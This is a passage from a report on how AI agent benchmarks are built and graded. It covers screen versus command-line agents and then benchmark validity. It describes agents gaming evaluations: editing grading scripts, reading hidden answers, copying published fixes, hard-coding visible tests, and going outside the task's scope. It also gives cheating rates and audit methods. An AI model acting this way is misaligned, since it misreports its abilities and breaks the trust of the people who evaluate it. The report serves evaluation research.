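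The difference of 1.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The code version's score is still striking because, even if it passed all of the 45% of tasks that Epoch AI had counted as wholly or partly replaceable, it must also have passed another 34% of the benchmark's tasks. It even did better than the screen version with the image editor GIMP, passing 57.7% of those tasks to the screen version's 42.3%. The screen version did better with the word processor, by 87.0% to 78.3%. Each application has too few tasks for these differences to be reliable.

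The code version also took about half as many steps, 14.3 on average compared with 29.0. One command can change a whole spreadsheet column, while an agent using a mouse may need a new screenshot after every click.

Li and colleagues produced these scores using GPT-5.5 as a judge instead of OSWorld's own scripts. They gave it access to the virtual machine, told it to accept any route that achieved what the user wanted, and then reviewed its reasoning by hand. This was sensible, since some of the original scripts reject correct work done through files, but the 79.1% is therefore not comparable with official OSWorld scores.

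A second experiment seems to contradict the first. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared graphical and command-line interfaces on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same instructions, starting states and graders. All three models tested both ways did much better with the graphical interface.

| Model | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Prepared commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
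| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

This is probably because these agents couldn't write whatever code they liked. Zhou and colleagues told them to use a fixed set of commands for each application and not to edit its files directly. Those commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' checks. The researchers examined 80 failed command-line runs by GPT-5.5 and attributed 93.8% of them to missing or faulty commands.

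The researchers then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, using the graders' code to find out what was missing. Its success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than any agent achieved with the screen. They acknowledge that 69.3% is an upper bound, because the repairs were made to fit these particular graders. Still, the increase is strong evidence that the original gap came mostly from the commands and not from a general advantage of working on a screen.

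The two kinds of agent had trouble with different tasks. Every command-line agent completed a four-page diagram of a software system, because its commands could create pages, shapes and connecting lines directly. Every screen-based agent failed, and in the run the researchers describe, the agent ran out of steps with most of the diagram unfinished. The results were reversed when the task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor. Audacity has a simple menu for this, but the prepared commands didn't reliably create the labels.

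Knowing which menus to use was not the main difficulty for the screen-based agents. When Zhou and colleagues added step-by-step directions to 176 tasks, GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. The agent still had to click accurately and keep track of a long sequence of actions.

*OpenComputer* (2026) also reports that screen-based agents passed more tasks than a command-line agent on the 343 tasks that both could attempt, although the command-line agent was much faster. This does not independently support the result of Zhou and colleagues, because they adapted their tasks from the OpenComputer benchmark.

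On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that all three command-line agents beat all three screen-based ones. However, the researchers chose the 45 tasks to favour commands, and some involved filtering or adding up many items. The command-line agents also used leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7, while the others used much smaller open models. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the lead came from the interface.

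### Tasks that need both

Many working agents have both a screen and a command line. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), the researchers' own model solved a net 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks when it had a command line as well as a screen. A benchmark that allows only one interface may therefore underestimate what an agent can do for a user who allows both.

WeaveBench includes only tasks that its designers believe need both the command line and the screen. In one workflow, the agent notices a burst of errors on a website's monitoring dashboard, edits the server's settings file, and checks the dashboard again. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the 114 tasks when it could use both, 3.5% with the command line alone and 1.8% with the screen alone.

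This large difference is partly a result of how the designers chose the tasks, so it doesn't show how often ordinary work needs both interfaces. The screen-only score is also partly due to screenshots filling the model's memory before the task ended. Some tasks need the screen because their instructions require screenshots as evidence.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a WeaveBench run that scored zero because of this kind of requirement. The agent had to correct the heading styles in a document. It edited the underlying file directly and stopped when the headings looked right, but the task required the changes to go through the word processor. The score is fair if the aim is to test use of the application, but it could be a false fail for a user who only wants correct headings.

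In another of their examples, the agent repaired a spreadsheet formula by editing the file directly, but errors were still there when the spreadsheet program reopened it. An agent that works only on files can miss faults that a person would see on opening the document.

A benchmark can also try to force agents to use a graphical interface. *OSWorld 2.0* treats operating that interface as the main skill it tests. But Ma and colleagues ran it with agents that could also use the command line, so readers comparing OSWorld 2.0 scores have to check which tools each agent had.

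### Does it matter which coding tools an agent has?

Coding agents usually have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and for running commands. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested an agent whose only tool executes code in a session that stays open. They compared it with the same agent using its normal tools, and with a version that had typed commands and tools for reading files but none for editing them.

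They ran 93 new computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench tasks three times each in every version. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.5. The table compares the single-tool version with the cheaper of the other two.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | None | 24.6% lower |
| Computation | Codex | 2.5 points higher | 6.7% lower |
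| SWE-bench | Claude Code | 1.7 points lower | 14.4% higher |
| SWE-bench | Codex | 0.3 points higher | 19.9% lower |

Chance could explain all the differences in pass rate, as well as the cost differences of 6.7% and 14.4%. The evidence for the two large savings is much stronger, although the researchers could restrict Codex only by instructing it not to use its editing tool.

Claude Code wrote about 40% more text on the SWE-bench tasks when it had only the code tool, because it had to write a script for every edit. Codex saved money by combining several searches in one script and printing only the results it needed. The choice of tools may therefore affect cost comparisons much more than comparisons of success rates.

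This experiment suggests that one general tool can be enough for work already done in code. It doesn't show that a code-only rule is harmless in general, because every version of the agent could already run code and none of the tasks required a graphical application.

### The case for code-only output

The best reason to ask for code is that others can rerun it. The researchers who strengthened SWE-bench's tests could regrade thousands of old patches without rerunning the agents, because each patch contained everything the grader needed. A desktop task can be regraded this way only if someone saved the finished files or the whole virtual machine.

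Code is also easier to inspect than a finished result. A saved file containing only the word "south" doesn't show how the agent reached its answer, but a program does. A reviewer can find a mistake in the code, correct one line and run the program on next month's figures.

Code-only tests also need fewer resources to run. DSGym can run hundreds of agents at once in separate containers, without giving each one a desktop. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 took an average of 254 seconds per task when using commands and 456 seconds when using the screen, but it completed fewer tasks with commands.

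Much real work is done in code. Rahman and colleagues argue that data science is more than programming, but they based their task types partly on 100 highly rated Kaggle notebooks. For an analyst who works in notebooks, a test in a notebook session may be more realistic than one in which the agent has to find the "run" button in a screenshot.

Leaving out the screen can also make failures easier to interpret, because none of them can come from a misplaced click. DSGym includes 90 bioinformatics tasks that specialists developed from published research, and the best model answered only 43.3% correctly. Nie and colleagues examined 50 failures from each of four models and attributed 85% to 96% of them to misunderstandings of the biology or its specialised software.

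Code-only tests miss some skills even within data science. DSGym leaves out tasks that centre on charts, and an agent that computes a correct number may still be unable to present it clearly. DA-Code fills part of this gap by grading charts that agents make with code, so a benchmark can test some visual work without giving the agent a desktop.

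## Can an agent score without doing the task?

An agent can score without doing the task, sometimes by doing nothing. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, includes airline requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Capable agents also find shortcuts without being told about them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

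### What an agent can share with its grader

Some benchmarks have a researcher compare the model's answers with a written answer key that the model can't open. The key may have leaked into the model's training data, but nothing the model writes during the test can change the key or the comparison.

Executable evaluation can give the agent access to the grader, because the easiest place to run the agent's program or inspect its work is often the machine the agent used. If the agent and the grader share files, the agent may be able to read the stored answers or change the grading script. If they share memory, results from one program may still be there when the next one starts. An agent with a network connection may also be able to reach the public page the designers took the task from.

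One common way for an agent to score without doing the task is to find an existing answer and submit it. The developers' fix for a SWE-bench task, for example, is usually online and may also be in the version history supplied with the files. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-Bench Pro run in which the agent found the original fix in the public project and submitted it.

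A grader that the agent can edit is a more serious problem, because the agent can change what counts as success. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to improve published scientific models and gave them the original code, including the code that calculated the score. The misconduct it recorded included changing the evaluation script to favour the agent's own model.

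An agent can also get an answer from data left over from earlier work. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, did not clear correct results from the processor's memory before running the agent's code.

Some graders give credit to agents that haven't done the task. In one run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long tasks, the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The grader gave it full marks, even though the benchmark's validity check had flagged the submission as invalid. The agent hadn't tried to cheat, so a search for suspicious behaviour would have found nothing.

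Finally, an agent may see the tests that decide its score. Programmers often work with tests in view, so this isn't always a fault, but it is when there are no other tests. A program that handles only the visible cases will then pass, like the earlier program that always wrote "south".

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into a checklist for benchmark designers, based on 17 widely used benchmarks and on problems that other researchers had documented. Under the checklist, task validity means that designers should clear old data between tasks, keep the correct answers away from the agent and investigate odd results, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks. For outcome validity, a state check should cover every acceptable result, detect unwanted changes and require a result that an agent couldn't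 produce by a trivial change.

The τ-bench problem violates task validity because an agent can correctly leave the booking unchanged without knowing any ticketing rules. KernelBench's tests violate outcome validity because they cover too few kinds of input and so accept faulty code.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The researchers chose the ten for their popularity and range, so these figures don't show how common such problems are in benchmarks generally.

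KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points, and applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced overestimation by 33 points. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent that deliberately took a shortcut could score 100% without completing any of the jobs, but this isn't evidence that any published score was wrong.

Flawed text matching also overstated scores on WebArena by 5.2%. In the expert review by Lù and colleagues, however, false fails outweighed false passes, so the net effect was to understate scores.

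### An audit of 2,385 runs

A related requirement, which Shao and colleagues call "protocol validity", is that an agent should need the intended ability to earn the score. The protocol includes the task, the grader and everything the agent can read, change or learn from during the test.

The audit method HackDetect examines a finished run using the task's rules, the log of the agent's actions, the submitted work and the grader's record. A filter picks out events that might matter, such as reading a private file. For each event, a language model then assesses whether the benchmark made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the affected work received credit. A final check confirms that the files and events the model cites exist. A score counts as misleading if the grader gives full marks to an empty file, even though the agent used no shortcut, but not if the agent reads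 a hidden file and makes no use of it.

When they had a suitable comparison, the researchers also calculated how much the shortcut had added:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In five cases, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was largest for the missing book summary, which should have scored zero. These cases don't show how large the effect usually is.

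The highest rate of misleading scores was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494 times, and the audit found 331 of those passes (67%) misleading. Most often, the agent had found the scientific paper behind the problem and copied its solution. If all 331 attempts would otherwise have failed, the pass rate would fall from 51% to 17%. The true rate is probably between the two, since an agent that copied a solution might also have been able to work it out.

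Rates elsewhere ranged from zero to 21.7%, except on one benchmark, AutoLab. Averaging the rates would be wrong because the researchers selected the runs in five groups for looking suspicious.

AutoLab has 36 long research and engineering tasks, and the audit found a shortcut in 24 of them:

| Source of the shortcut | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Faults in the grading process | 11 |
| Hidden files or settings that the agent could read | 8 |
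| Publicly known answers | 4 |
| Predictable test data | 1 |

Grading faults and hidden information that the agent can read account for 19 of the 24. Designers can fix most of these faults without inventing a new task, for example by moving an answer file out of the agent's container or using different data for each timed trial.

Several agents in these 24 tasks ignored the shortcut, so the paper's abstract overstates the finding when it describes the tasks as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" (reward hacking means earning a score without doing the task). In one task, the agent had to write a program that combines two tables quickly. It could read the expected results, but it wrote a genuine program without using them.

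### How often do agents take shortcuts?

Whether an agent can score without doing the task depends heavily on the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test. The table covers nine of the 20 models.

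| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The small differences between models' cheating rates are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between a few per cent and more than half is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. These rates therefore don't show how much cheating raises a model's score on any particular benchmark.

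In July 2026, UK AISI published the rates at which AI agents tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. UK AISI treats its rates as minimums because the language model that read the logs may have missed some cases. The agents often didn't admit to cheating, so asking them would not have fixed this.

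In the experiment by Kouremetis, agents given ordinary instructions passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Excluding those, the pass rate was 26.1%. The agents cheated by searching for published solutions and reading answers from the evaluation's own files. An earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The two cheating rates aren't directly comparable, because NIST's is a share of all logs, including failures, whereas 37.1% is a share of passes, and the models were different. NIST also warned that its review could have missed cases.

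Copied answers have already changed a public ranking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE's tasks differ in other ways too, so this change doesn't measure the effect of copying. The 14-point drop that Cursor found when it closed off such sources is better evidence of that effect.

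Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. If a benchmark leaves one run's work where the next agent can read it, that agent may therefore copy a method of cheating as well as an answer.

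### Scores on visible and unseen tests

Researchers can detect shortcuts by comparing an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on tests it can't. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did this with 25 tasks in which a coding agent had to create, extend or improve another agent. In the ten creation tasks, the coding agent could try out the new agent on two example cases while building it. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six unseen cases.

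Eleven of the 50 creation runs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of the agents had hard-coded the responses to its two examples.

Most of this gap probably has causes other than cheating. The unseen cases deliberately cover parts of the written requirements that the examples leave out, so an incomplete agent would lose points even without cheating. Many of the finished agents also crashed or ran out of time. Across the creation runs whose logs the researchers traced, 58% of attempts at unseen cases failed a basic validity check.

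The five improvement tasks give a fairer comparison, because the visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. The coding agents raised scores by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 points on the unseen ones. Some of that difference is due to luck, since the procedure keeps whichever version did best on the visible cases. But the researchers read the logs and code and found that agents had tailored their work to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on the visible cases by sorting requests into the categories it had seen, but lost 15.1 points on the unseen cases.

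Hiding every test would make it harder for agents to understand what the user wants. When Wang and colleagues gave agents two examples instead of none, scores on unseen cases rose by 34.3 points in one task and 29.3 in another. It is therefore better to show agents some examples and score them on others.

### Does a weakness matter if agents ignore it?

Shao and colleagues argue that a shortcut in a benchmark matters even if an agent doesn't use it. A run without the shortcut shows how one agent behaved once, but a benchmark has to work for other agents and later runs. Designers can't rely on every agent to avoid shortcuts, and a more capable agent may find one that earlier agents missed.

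The differences between models strengthen this argument. Let p be the share of tasks an agent can do honestly, e the share of tasks with a shortcut, and c the chance that the agent uses the shortcut on a task it would otherwise fail. If shortcuts are equally common in easy and hard tasks, its score is:

s = p + (1 − p)ec

Suppose two agents can each do half the tasks, and a fifth of the tasks have a shortcut. If the first agent takes 1% of the shortcuts available to it, it scores 50.1%. If the second takes 60%, it scores 56%. The benchmark ranks the second agent higher although their abilities are equal.

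For some purposes, it works well for researchers to read the runs and remove dishonest passes. If the log shows that an agent wrote a genuine program and never opened the file of answers, the file is no reason to doubt that pass. In one test, HackDetect agreed with people on all 21 runs, including some in which agents had read a hidden file without using it.

But it missed 9 of 38 copied solutions in a sample from Frontier Science, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest ones. Some shortcuts are especially hard to see because the code looks normal. For example, programmers often store a result to avoid calculating it again. In a speed test that repeats the same input, this can let the program skip the work the test is meant to time, and a reader would need to know how the timing works to notice.

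Even a perfect reading of the logs couldn't show what an agent would have scored honestly. In Kouremetis's experiment, 26.1% is only a lower bound on the honest success rate, because some agents that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it. Finding out requires another run with the shortcut closed. Reading the logs can justify confidence in particular passes, but it doesn't replace fixing the benchmark, especially when the fix is as simple as moving a file.

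### Repairs and their costs

| Repair | What it prevents or detects | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grading on a separate machine | Readable answers and changes to the grader | Someone has to package the work so that it runs elsewhere |
| Fresh hidden data | Stored results and work tailored to visible tests | Designers must keep producing valid new cases |
| Limited network access | Copying published answers | Agents also lose legitimate sources and downloads |
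| A do-nothing baseline | Graders that accept empty work | It misses any shortcut that requires an action |
| Reading the runs | Shortcuts that leave evidence in the log | It takes time and misses some cases |

Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, Agent4Sci, combines several of these fixes. Their pilot study used 12 scientific machine-learning tasks with the original code and data, and agents gamed the evaluation in five. Some reported results on only a favourable part of the test data, and others used the test data to choose a model or wrote the final outputs directly into their code.

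In the full benchmark, the agent receives only training and validation data. It submits its code and trained model, and a separate evaluation agent runs them on test data that the first agent could never read. A third agent checks the log for misconduct. It flagged none of the runs by four leading coding agents on 25 tasks. Zhong and colleagues had three different models recheck half the runs, and those models also flagged none. The auditors caught every known case of cheating from the pilot.

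This is good evidence that the new procedure prevents the kinds of cheating seen in the pilot. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the agent from the grader, because the researchers also clarified the tasks, repaired the data splits and rewrote some of the code. The auditors could also all have missed an unfamiliar kind of cheating.

Building the benchmark was laborious because people had to reproduce each published result before the task could be included, and two reviewers checked every task. Three of the 20 benchmarks needed training code that the original scientists had not released. Only ten benchmarks from one conference's 497 candidate papers met the requirements. Strict separation may therefore limit the kinds of work a benchmark can cover.

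Separating the machines also isn't enough if the agent's program can read the answers when it runs during grading. It is safer to give the program only the inputs and compare its outputs with the answers elsewhere. Desktop benchmarks can similarly copy the finished file out of the virtual machine, as OSWorld does, but the grader still relies on evidence from a computer that the agent controlled.

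Hidden data can leak through feedback. In a task from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, the grader reported the error on each case, and an agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden targets. Designers can limit the number of submissions or report less detail, but this also gives honest agents less help finding their mistakes.

Telling agents not to cheat is easier than blocking the network, but less reliable. Kouremetis found that the strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's systems. Blocking access is harder for tasks that require web research, because the agent needs the web to do them. Designers of those tasks can instead avoid problems whose solutions are already published.

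A do-nothing baseline takes little effort to run. If an empty response scores 38%, a score of 35% is no achievement. Designers can also run a known correct solution, which should pass every task, to find faults that would make agents fail even when they do the task correctly. Neither test finds subtler shortcuts. Finding those requires a deliberate search like the one in OSWorld 2.0's audits.

Shao and colleagues recommend repeating an audit whenever the tasks, the grader, the scaffold or the agents change. A benchmark used to test every new model therefore needs regular audits, and language models will probably have to read most of the logs. People can check a sample of the passes as well as the runs that the model flags, since checking only flagged runs would never reveal what it missed.
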